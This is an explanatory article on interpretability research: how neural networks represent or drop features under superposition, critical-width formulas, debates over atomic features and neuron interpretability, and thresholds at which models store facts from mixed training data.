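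Each feature still has either a substantial vector or one near zero. Average scores on a test covering many concepts would therefore improve smoothly as models got wider, even if each concept went from absent to present in one step.

All 10,000 features in this experiment are statistically identical, so which ones the network drops must depend on chance in training, such as the random starting vectors and the examples sampled. When Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten random seeds, the fraction of features represented barely changed. Two models could therefore represent the same number of features but lack different ones.

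Real concepts differ in frequency and importance, so chance probably matters most for those that are only just worth representing. A safety tester who knew exactly what text a model was trained on might still have to examine that particular model to tell whether it has one of these borderline concepts.

### Unequal frequencies

To make the data more realistic, Guo and colleagues set the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/i^ε. When ε is 0, all features are equally frequent. With 10,000 features, the most common is about six times as frequent as the rarest when ε is 0.2, and 10,000 times as frequent when ε is 1.

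Common features were more likely to be represented, and rare ones were represented last as the width increased. Representing every feature therefore required a wider model than with equal frequencies, but the total error was lower because the network gave common features more room and less crosstalk. The transition still occurred when the number of active features varied more from input to input, although this also raised the critical width.

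The split into two groups was clear only up to an exponent ε of about 1. At 2, vector lengths varied continuously from the most common feature to the rarest, even in narrow models, with no natural line between represented and dropped features. Very unequal data can therefore produce graded representation. Liu and colleagues counted tokens in four large collections of text and found an exponent close to 1, at the edge of the range where the split is clear. The exponent for concepts could be different, and a larger one would weaken the case for all-or-nothing representation.

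### What mathematicians have proved

Guo and colleagues rely on approximations, such as treating crosstalk as if it followed a bell curve. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove exact results about a simpler problem, which is to determine when the toy model's output will be positive for exactly the active features. Each of their features is either off or on at a fixed strength, and they choose the vectors in advance instead of training them.

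This works with high probability if the vectors are evenly spread, no two overlap much, features are active independently, and the number active is well below m/log n. The width therefore has to be well above Ē log n, which is close to the formula for the critical width. The explicit guarantee requires a much larger width. For 10,000 features with 50 active, the width must exceed 5,800 for all 10,000 outputs to be correct with 99 per cent certainty. The toy model is trained only to keep the average error low, so it can use a much narrower layer.

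Typical inputs are much easier than the worst ones, so a guarantee for every combination of active features needs far more width, as it did for the linear measurements that Garg and colleagues studied. At a width of 265, even an ideal arrangement, with equal overlap between all pairs of vectors, would cover only combinations of up to eight features.

These theorems support the form of the critical-width formula, but they only give conditions under which a given set of vectors works. They do not prove that training will find such a set, or that it will drop features when the layer is narrower.

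### Weak and strong superposition

Weight decay, like width, can reduce how many features survive. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, most of which had 1,000 features and widths of 10 to 100, strong weight decay left vector lengths clustered near 0 and 1. They call this state *weak superposition*. It is an extreme case of partial representation, in which only about as many features as dimensions keep a vector. With little or negative weight decay, the models reached what they call *strong superposition*, which corresponds to full representation.

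The critical-width formula helps reconcile the two sets of experiments. In most of the models that Liu and colleagues trained, only one feature was active at a time on average. With 1,000 equally frequent features, the formula gives a critical width of about 7. It is not reliable for so few active features, and unequal frequencies would raise the figure, but even the narrowest of these models was probably wide enough to represent every feature. Weight decay made them drop features they could have represented. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay, and their models dropped features because of crosstalk.

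Under weak superposition, the error came almost entirely from missing features and could be calculated by adding up their frequencies. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, doubling the width should reduce this error by only about 13 per cent. Under strong superposition, doubling the width roughly halves the error. Both curves are smooth, so how fast a model improves with width is more informative than how smoothly it improves.

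Vector lengths could form two clusters even under strong superposition, but neither cluster was near zero. Common features had vectors slightly longer than 1, with small overlaps. Rarer features had vectors slightly shorter than 1, and some of their overlaps with one another stayed large as the width increased. A rare concept may therefore have a vector of length close to 1 and still be hard to tell apart from other rare concepts.

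### The evidence from open language models

Liu and colleagues examined four model families with public weights (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) to find out which regime real models are in. The models ranged from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used its row in the *language model head* as its representation vector. The language model head is the final table of weights, which turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

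In every model, even the shortest token vector had a length clearly above zero. Pythia-410M, for example, has nonzero vectors for all of its about 50,000 tokens, although its width is only 1,024. The average squared overlap between vectors fell roughly in inverse proportion to width, as it does when many vectors spread out through a space. After allowing for the part of the error that does not depend on model size, the remaining error was proportional to width to the power of −0.91, close to the toy model's inverse relation.

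This is evidence against all-or-nothing representation at the level of tokens. If these models had dropped the tokens they had no room for, some vectors would cluster at lengths near zero. The finding is compatible with the theory of the critical width, which predicts full representation in a wide enough layer. But it means that making these models wider would not add any previously missing tokens.

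The link between overlaps and error is less certain. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the language model head but do not identify what makes error fall throughout the network. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so width may not be the only cause of the lower error.

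### What tokens reveal about rarer concepts

Tokens are probably the easiest case for full representation, because only one token comes next at each position. With one active feature out of 50,000, the critical-width formula gives about 11 dimensions, and these models have hundreds or thousands. That figure is only a rough indication, since the formula assumes a different measure of error and many active features. But the gap is large enough to expect full representation of tokens, whether or not other concepts are fully represented. A middle layer may have to represent hundreds of concepts at once, so the critical width there could be close to the actual width.

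Developers also tend to choose tokens for the vocabulary because they are common. The name of an obscure toxin may have no token of its own, so the model has to assemble the concept from fragments in its earlier layers. The language model head has no row for such a concept, so its row lengths cannot show whether the model represents it.

A token can have a nonzero vector even if the model has learned little about it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes tokens that rarely or never appear in training and can make a model produce garbled output. They exist because developers usually build the vocabulary separately, from a smaller set of text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) recounts an early case in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not correctly repeat certain tokens whose vectors were close to the average of all token vectors.

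Training a language model may itself lengthen the vectors of unimportant tokens, because the model has to give low scores at every position to tokens that do not come next. Liu and colleagues suggest that this favours a nonzero vector pointing away from the others, even for an unimportant token. Such a vector would help the model avoid predicting the token without containing much about its meaning. Strong superposition in the language model head is therefore poor evidence that a model represents rare concepts.

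### Distilling Pythia-410M into narrower models

*Distillation* trains a small "student" model to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Narrow students usually stop improving before they match the teacher, and the remaining gap is called the *distillation floor*. The proposed explanation is that a narrow student has no room for some of the teacher's features. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, looked for these dropped features in the middle layers.

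Their teacher was Pythia-410M. To count its features, they trained sparse autoencoders on three of its 24 layers. In layer 12 they found 28,665 features that were active at least occasionally, with an average of 218 active at once. From these counts they calculated a critical width of 1,065. Their formula reduces to the one that Guo and colleagues derived, which here gives 218 × ln(28,665/218), or about 1,065. The critical widths for the other two layers were 1,147 and 1,186.

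They trained five students with the same depth and vocabulary as the teacher. The table compares the number of features that should fit in each student with the gap that remained after training. The gap is in nats per token, and zero means the student and teacher make identical predictions.

| Student width | Features that should fit | Features left over | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 25,219 | 1.320 |
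| 256 | 6,892 | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 7,989 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 1,097 | 0.586 |

The teacher's width is 1,024, so by this calculation it has no room for 1,097 of its features. Yet Sarkar and Deka found all 28,665 in its activations. The teacher has more features than dimensions, so it must be in superposition. Sarkar and Deka take the result as a sign of this, but a critical width above 1,024 would mean that the teacher had dropped some features. The discrepancy is only about 4 per cent, and the researchers expect errors of 5 to 15 per cent near the boundary, so the estimate is too imprecise to show which side of the transition the teacher is on.

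The inputs to the formula are also uncertain. The autoencoders had 32,768 slots, so they could not have found more features than that, but doubling the feature count would raise the critical width by only about 150. The number of features active at once matters much more, and it depends on how strongly the autoencoder's training penalises activity. For layer 8, the paper reports an average of 235 active features in its results but about 7,400 in its description of the training. Using the larger figure would raise the critical width from 1,147 to about 10,600.

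The gaps shrink with width, as the theory predicts. But the student of width 1,024 has the same design as the teacher and could match it perfectly with the same weights, so its gap of 0.586 must come from something other than width, most likely incomplete training. The students were trained on about 490 million tokens, and training the narrowest for a third longer reduced its gap by another 2.8 per cent.

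Sarkar and Deka treat this 0.586 as a fixed baseline and attribute the rest of each gap to missing features, which would account for just over half of the narrowest student's gap. Their predictions, rescaled and added to a fitted baseline, match the five gaps closely. However, Sarkar and Deka also report that a smooth power law with no cut-off fits slightly better and puts the baseline at only 0.13. Five points are too few to choose between these accounts. The narrowest student also has 18 million parameters, compared with 405 million in the widest, so it has less capacity to compute with features as well as less room to represent them.

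A more direct test used probes to detect six broad concepts (questions, French, code, sports, legal text and medical text) in the activations of the teacher and three of the students. Even at a width of 128, where the theory predicts the loss of 88 per cent of the features, the probes detected all six about as well as in the teacher. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 98.9 per cent for French and from 96.5 to 94.1 per cent for sports. Sarkar and Deka argue that many features contribute to each broad concept and enough of them survive, while the student loses thousands of finer distinctions.

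That is plausible, and it would mean that a model could recognise medical text while lacking a feature for a particular drug or toxin. But they did not probe any of the individual features that should have disappeared, and they call this an important next step. The experiment shows that narrower students match the teacher less well, but not whether they have dropped some features completely or represent many of them less clearly.

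## Whether real language models contain discrete concepts

In the toy model, researchers choose the features, so they can measure the length of every feature's vector and count the ones near zero. They have no such list of features for a language model. Asking whether a language model has dropped a concept makes sense only if the model contains units that could be wholly present or wholly absent. As before, "all-or-nothing" refers to a single concept and its representation vector.

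The all-or-nothing claim requires discrete features but not superposition. If a model had no discrete features, "cat" would blend into "pet" and "animal" with no natural boundary, and there would be no correct count of the concepts the model represents. A model might also have discrete features without superposition, with each feature in its own neuron. That would contradict much of the theory about crosstalk, but the model could still lack a neuron for some concepts, and so not represent them at all.

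### Features that split

Researchers usually list a model's features with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a *dictionary* of directions. They choose the size of the dictionary and how many directions it may use for one input, rather than deriving these numbers from the model.

Early results suggested that the listed features were products of how the autoencoder was trained. Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn different features. A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, a small dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, while a larger one had separate features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues concluded that such dictionaries are not complete lists of indivisible units. They found that the lists were incomplete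 by moving features between dictionaries, and they trained a second autoencoder on the first one's features, which broke those features into smaller parts.

If splitting continued without end, the number of concepts present in a model and the number missing would both depend on the size of the dictionary.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that the splitting ends. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions, or features, from a fixed list of M. The directions must also differ enough that the ones in a sum can be identified from the sum alone. They prove that this list is the only efficient one if every combination of K features occurs in some text. Any shorter list that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions. They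 call the features on the efficient list *atomic*.

They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which takes two words instead of one: "sidewalktree" and a word for "no sidewalk". The vocabulary is then no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk".

The *recovery principle* extends this reasoning to dictionaries that are too small to hold every atomic feature. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs in which atomic feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all atomic features except the m most common. An autoencoder with m directions and close to the lowest possible error will recover feature i whenever

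pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. T(m) shrinks as the dictionary grows, so larger dictionaries should recover a longer run of the most common features while keeping those that smaller dictionaries had already found.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary of 10,000 directions is guaranteed to recover only on the order of 100 features. With an exponent close to 1, like that of token frequencies, the guaranteed number hardly grows as the dictionary gets larger. Autoencoders recovered far more features than this in simulations, so the support for the theory comes mainly from experiments.

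### Three predictions and their tests

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two large *embedding models*, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained autoencoders on the vectors for 90 million texts, with dictionary sizes doubling from 512 to 131,072.

If atomic features exist, many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Of the 4,096 directions in one dictionary for a Gemini model, 72.6 per cent had a close match in each of the five larger dictionaries, and the figure for a Nemotron model was 69.4 per cent. Two directions counted as a close match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

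Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across pairs of datasets. One pair separated texts based on Wikipedia from other texts. For comparison, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most and does not require sparsity. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched, and typically about 1 per cent.

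The last prediction is that a broad feature lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Suppose a model has atomic features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for only one feature learns a blend that is active for every pet. With room for two, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can separate "pet", "dog" and "cat". Peng and colleagues call the blends *molecules*.

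This pattern appeared in features for the first letters of an input. In the dictionary of size 512, one feature was active for 88 to 100 per cent of the inputs in each of four groups, those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At size 2,048, the broadest remaining feature was active for all the "ah" inputs but only 24 to 39 per cent of each other group. At size 131,072, the dictionary had a feature for "a" that was active for at least 93 per cent of every group, as well as separate features for the two-letter beginnings. Across three hierarchies (first letters, places and species), average recovery was highest at the two largest sizes.

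The dip disappeared when the small dictionaries could use as many directions per input as the largest one. In this case, at least, splitting came from a limit the researchers had set rather than from the model.

These results make it more likely that models have definite units, but they don't establish the all-or-nothing claim. In the theory, every atomic direction has a length of exactly 1 and all differences in strength come from the inputs, so it can't distinguish a concept that the model represents faintly from one that comes up faintly in the text. The order in which dictionaries recover features also doesn't show how clearly the model represents them, since a small dictionary can miss a rare feature that is clear in the model.

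Peng and colleagues suggest that larger language models might learn a growing subset of one shared set of atoms, which would mean the models themselves learn atoms in an all-or-nothing way. So far they have found that about 11,000 of the 131,072 features in the largest Gemini dictionary (8 per cent) closely match a Nemotron feature, including one for milkvetch plants. By a looser standard, 21 per cent match. This comparison between two models does not test what happens as one model grows.

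Some of the agreement between dictionaries may come from the texts rather than from anything the models learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Running the same tests on an untrained embedding model would show how much of the 70 per cent agreement depends on training. An embedding also summarises a whole text, whereas a chatbot's activations change from token to token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing those activations next.

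Other researchers explain splitting by the shape of the features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) argues that some features, such as the circle of weekdays, need two or more dimensions. An autoencoder limited to single directions has to use many of them to cover such a feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also questions the assumption that each concept is one direction. Peng and colleagues reply that a few atomic features with correlated strengths can produce curved shapes, and they give examples for dates and colours. Either way, a model could completely lack the weekday circle, just as it could lack a single direction. Researchers would have to measure the size of the circle instead of the length of one vector.

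### One direction with four effects

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges the link between directions and concepts. Researchers can *steer* a model by adding a vector to its activations. On the linear view, adding more of a vector should strengthen its effect, and adding two vectors should produce both effects. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards their own task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third.

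If ordinary features behaved this way, the length of a vector would not measure how well a model represents a concept. Four concepts could share one direction and differ only in length, and later layers might detect the shortest vector as reliably as the longest. The concepts could still be discrete, but we could not identify the missing concepts by counting vectors with lengths near zero.

One objection is that Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, and a model may never produce them when it processes text. Hewitt sees no reason to regard vectors from autoencoders or averaged activations as more natural, notes that trained vectors steer better, and invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. The theory of atomic features suggests one definition, because it covers only activations that real inputs produce, each a sum of a few directions. A vector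 that pushes the model outside that set could have strange effects without contradicting the theory. Researchers could check whether Hewitt's vectors do this. Until they have checked, the experiments give strong reason for caution about steering, but weaker reason for caution about claims of how models represent the text they process.

### Neurons with one main job

Other objections from late 2026 start from neurons. Most large language models are transformers, in which a vector called the *residual stream* passes from layer to layer. Each layer has a block of neurons, the *MLP*, that takes its input from this stream, and each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector back to the stream. Researchers had long thought these neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be interpretable. The best-known example of such mixing was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded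 to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation for the mixing.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had helped find the original example of superposition, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. On re-examination, Cammarata found that none did. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99 to 100 per cent of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) had one main job.

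Cammarata trained the image model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. Neurons in the small versions covered coarser concepts, not combinations of unrelated things. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. A narrow model might therefore keep "car" but lose the difference between a taxi and a sports car, rather than drop a concept entirely or represent everything less clearly. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues similarly merged features that were always active together. This loss of detail could still be all-or-nothing if each distinction were either present or missing, or it could be gradual, with neurons for taxis and sports cars responding more differently as models grow.

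The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the examined neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single dominant function, though some had several. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that such results may depend on the texts used, and that nonsense or malicious prompts might give different results.

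inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models thus have more room but also more active at once. This matters for the critical width, which depends mainly on how many features are active together. The counts cover all layers, however, and a neuron need not correspond to one feature.

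In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" for both of these seemingly unrelated subjects, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact.

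On this evidence, a single neuron could plausibly represent a concept that a model either has or lacks, but a fact is not stored in any single unit. A model might therefore lose a fact gradually, one neuron at a time, even if every concept involved were discrete.

Shone and Dunlap's method is less suited to rare concepts. They interpret a neuron's vector with the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how a change in the residual stream affects the model's output and expresses the result as tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that many concepts take several tokens to name and that the lens works best in the middle layers. The lens could therefore miss a neuron for an obscure toxin whose name is split into several tokens.

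### Superposition between the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream that connects the neurons but not in the neurons themselves, at least in well-trained models close to their full capacity. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs much more compression, that superposition everywhere would cause too much crosstalk, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), which used a method that breaks a model's weights into parts and found fewer working parts in the MLP blocks than there were neurons.

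Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, make a similar point about the residual stream. Even if researchers had a perfect list of features, the connections between them would still pass through a space with too few dimensions to keep them apart.

If Linsefors is right, the all-or-nothing claim applies differently to the residual stream and to neurons. The residual stream resembles the toy model's hidden layer, where features share dimensions. Among neurons, each feature would have either its own neuron or none, which is a stricter rule than the toy model's. A model with room to spare would not need to use superposition or drop any features.

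### Measuring a gap

A dictionary or a survey of neurons lists only the concepts a model contains, so it is not enough by itself to count the missing ones. A test of the all-or-nothing claim has to start with a list from outside the model, such as several thousand plant species. The species should be about equally common in the training text. Otherwise, two clusters might appear only because the list mixed well-known plants with obscure ones.

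The researchers would then need texts that describe each species without naming it. If the name appears, a probe may detect its tokens even in a model that has learned nothing about the plant. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes similar controls for models that process computer code. It compares examples of a construct in its usual role with examples where the same token has another role, and uses ordinary code to measure a neuron's normal activity. Descriptions of closely related species would be a further control for plants, because a model that has only the broader concept would respond to all of them alike.

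For each species, the researchers could average the activations for its descriptions, subtract the average for its closest relatives, and divide the length of the difference by the ordinary variation in that direction. This ratio is a better measure than a probe's accuracy, which can only range from chance to 100 per cent and so can squeeze graded values into two clusters. Computing the ratio in an untrained copy of the model would give a baseline for concepts the model has not learned. Adding artificial vectors of known length to the activations would show the shortest vector the test can detect.

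If the all-or-nothing view is right, the ratios in a narrow model should form one cluster near the untrained value and another well above it. Across models that differ only in width, individual species should move from the lower cluster to the upper one as width increases, with few in between at any width. Retraining with different random seeds should change which borderline species are missing. If the graded view is right, the ratios should form a single cluster that rises with width. If Cammarata's account of image models also holds for language, narrow models should recognise a plant's family before they can distinguish the species within that family.

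Hewitt's results are a reason not to rely on length alone. The researchers should also remove each difference from the activations and test whether the model gets worse at predicting text about that species but not about its relatives. A species in the upper cluster should pass this test, while there should be no difference to remove for a species in the lower cluster.

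## How facts are stored or left out when kinds of data compete

Facts compete for room in a model's weights with everything else the model learns from its training text. Here, "all-or-nothing" refers to a single stored fact, or to a whole collection of facts that a model learns or misses together.

### Biographies mixed with web text

The most direct evidence of this competition comes from models that Gu and colleagues trained on web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. All five are random, so a model can reproduce them reliably only by memorising them. The *mixing ratio* is the fraction of training tokens that come from the biographies. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true value exactly.

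For Pythia-style models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, trained on data that included 320,000 biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical model size and then rose quickly to more than 60 per cent. The critical size was smaller at higher mixing ratios.

The mixing ratio had a similar threshold when model size was fixed. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing at ratios up to 0.3 and about 80 per cent at 0.4. The rise was less steep for a model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies with three random seeds at each ratio. Random guessing would score about 0.4 per cent.

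| Mixing ratio | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 7.3 |
| 0.35 | 27.5 |
| 0.40 | 40.4 |
| 0.45 | 58.1 |

To test whether the models at low ratios had seen each biography too few times, the researchers trained the smaller model 16 times longer at a ratio of 0.2, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy stayed near zero. The larger model also recalled almost nothing at this ratio after seeing each biography about 200 times. At high ratios, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the ratio, but at low ratios it grew much faster as the ratio fell. The experiments can't show whether a model below the threshold would never learn the biographies or would only take impractically long.

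The same transition appeared in the loss on the biographies, which falls whenever the right answer becomes more probable. This suggests that the threshold was not just an artifact of exact matching, which counts partial knowledge as wrong. The transition also remained under different batch sizes and learning rates.

Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold in the mixing ratio. These runs are weaker evidence for competition over capacity, because they used only 20,000 and 10,000 biographies, far fewer than models of this size can store. They also trained on at most 2 billion tokens, so their thresholds may have come from short training instead.

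### Thresholds for procedures

A threshold can also apply to learning a procedure. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, and mixed the collection with general web text. Accuracy on new slope problems again stayed low until the model or the mixing ratio was large enough. In a typical run at a ratio of 0.4, the model saw fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems but solved 60 per cent of the test questions, so it had not simply memorised answers.

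They repeated the test with a task that rules out memorisation more firmly, finding the largest of 30 numbers. There are 10⁶⁰ possible lists, yet a model with 70 million parameters reached 60 per cent accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples. This task also had thresholds in both size and ratio.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a similar result in small models learning to compare entities. When synthetic examples of the task made up 0.01 per cent of the training text, the internal feature for the correct method stayed near zero throughout training. At 1 per cent, the models learned to solve the task. A procedure can need a much smaller share of the data than the biographies did because every example teaches the same thing, while the 320,000 biographies split their share among 1.6 million separate facts.

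### How much room the facts needed

The models that recalled nothing probably had enough room for the biographies. A birth date in this data has 33,600 possible values, or about 15 bits of information, and the five facts about each person total about 46 bits. All 320,000 biographies therefore contain roughly 15 million bits.

Estimates of how much a model can store depend on the method. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models store about 2 bits per parameter when trained on artificial facts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn. The amount memorised levelled off once a model was full. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and found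 only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters could hold about 56 million bits if all its parameters contribute, nearly four times what the biographies need. The better explanation for why it recalled nothing at a ratio of 0.2 is therefore that training could reduce the overall error more by using that room for web text, not that the model lacked total room.

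### The knapsack account

Gu and colleagues compare training to the knapsack problem, in which someone must choose the most valuable load that fits in a bag of limited size. They assume that a well-trained model achieves the lowest average loss its capacity allows. Each extra unit of capacity should then go to whichever kind of data it reduces the loss on more, after weighting by that data's share of the training mix.

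When all the facts are equally common, each bit stored brings the same return until the model has stored them all. A model trained only on such facts would therefore know an amount proportional to its size, with no threshold. Web text has diminishing returns, because a model learns the most useful patterns first. In a mixture, capacity goes first to web text. Once the return on web text falls to the return on facts, further capacity goes to facts until the model has stored them all, and then to web text again.

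In a simplified example, let the loss on web text be M^(−0.5), and let each unit of capacity spent on facts reduce the loss on facts by 0.001. The return on web text is then 0.5 × M^(−1.5). If facts make up 10 per cent of the data, the two weighted returns are equal when

0.9 × 0.5 × M^(−1.5) = 0.1 × 0.001

This gives M^(1.5) = 4,500, or M ≈ 273. A model smaller than this should store no facts. If facts make up 20 per cent of the data, the equation becomes 0.8 × 0.5 × M^(−1.5) = 0.2 × 0.001, and the critical size falls to about 159.

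Suppose that all the facts together take up 50 units. At a mixing ratio of 10 per cent, a model of size 273 should store none of them, a model of size 298 half, and a model of size 323 all. Recall rises steeply but continuously between these sizes. Researchers who trained only models of sizes 200 and 400 would see it jump from none of the facts to all of them. Recall also rises steeply with the mixing ratio. A model of size 200 should store no facts at ratios below about 15 per cent and all of them at ratios above about 21 per cent.

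In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, a strict choice between features required increasing returns. Here, constant returns on one kind of data and diminishing returns on the other are enough to make a network below a critical size store none of the facts.

More generally, if the loss on web text falls in proportion to M^(−α), the critical mixing ratio is approximately

r_crit ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

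where p is how often each fact appears within the fact data. Larger models therefore learn facts at lower ratios, and a dataset containing fewer facts, each repeated more often, needs a smaller share of the mix.

This suggests that a model might learn more if developers removed some of the facts. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2, where it had recalled almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. When they kept only a quarter of the biographies and repeated them more often, accuracy over the original 1.28 million rose to 23.5 per cent, so the model had learned nearly everything it was still shown. Accuracy reached 39.8 per cent with 720,000 biographies but fell to 1.2 per cent with 800,000, although each biography appeared only 10 per cent less often. Differences in model size or the total amount of biographical text cannot explain this change,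 which is the sharpest in their results.

The same reasoning worked on real biographies from Wikipedia. Adding very short versions of the facts, equal to 30 per cent of the original text's length, made each fact three times as frequent without changing the total number of biographical tokens. The model then learned about 20 times as many facts. Filtering a topic out of the training text makes its facts less frequent and could push them below the threshold.

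### Thresholds for datasets and for single facts

The biographies crossed the threshold together because they were all equally common. Ordinary text contains facts of very different frequencies, so there would be no single size at which a model suddenly learned most of them. The theory instead predicts a threshold frequency for each fact:

f_crit ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

A model should store a fact only if the fact appears more often than this threshold in the whole training mix. Unlike p, this frequency already accounts for the mixing ratio.

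To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, and made them 1 per cent of the training data. For each model, they recorded the frequency of the most common group on which accuracy was below 80 per cent. This frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, close to the exponent of 1.28 that the formula predicts from the loss on web text. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

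They found a similar power law in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families. They tested the models on 14,000 questions based on Wikidata and used page views of the matching Wikipedia articles as a rough measure of frequency. The relation is too loose to identify a model's size from its knowledge. When they used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95 per cent range was 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

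These tests support the predicted link between size and frequency, but they do not show that any single fact appears abruptly. The researchers defined the threshold as the point where accuracy crosses a chosen level, and a gradual decline in accuracy from common to rare facts would also cross that level.

The knapsack theory predicts when a whole dataset becomes worth learning, but when a model learns only part of it, the theory does not always determine whether each fact is stored fully, partly or not at all. If facts are equally common, storing every bit of half the facts reduces the loss by the same amount as storing half the bits of every fact. A half-stored fact might narrow a birth city down to 14 of the 200 possibilities. If every fact has a different frequency, a bit about a common fact is always worth more than a bit about a rarer one. An optimal model would then store the common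 facts fully and the rare ones not at all, with at most one partly stored fact at the border.

### The storage limit of a simple memory

The knapsack account treats capacity as a single number. Research on *linear associative memories* examines how weights might store facts and how recall fails when there are too many. Such a memory is a d-by-d table of weights, W. Each fact links an input vector, such as one for a person, to an output vector for the answer. To recall a fact, the memory multiplies the input vector by W and scores the result against every possible output vector. Recall succeeds if the right answer scores highest.

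Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated the largest number of facts, p, that such a memory can hold when the vectors are random and every fact has its own answer. For large d the limit is

p · log p / d² = 1/2

where the logarithm is natural. They derived it for a simplified version in which each question has its own set of wrong answers. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, then proved the same limit for the original problem. Below it, some table of weights recalls every fact, and above it none does.

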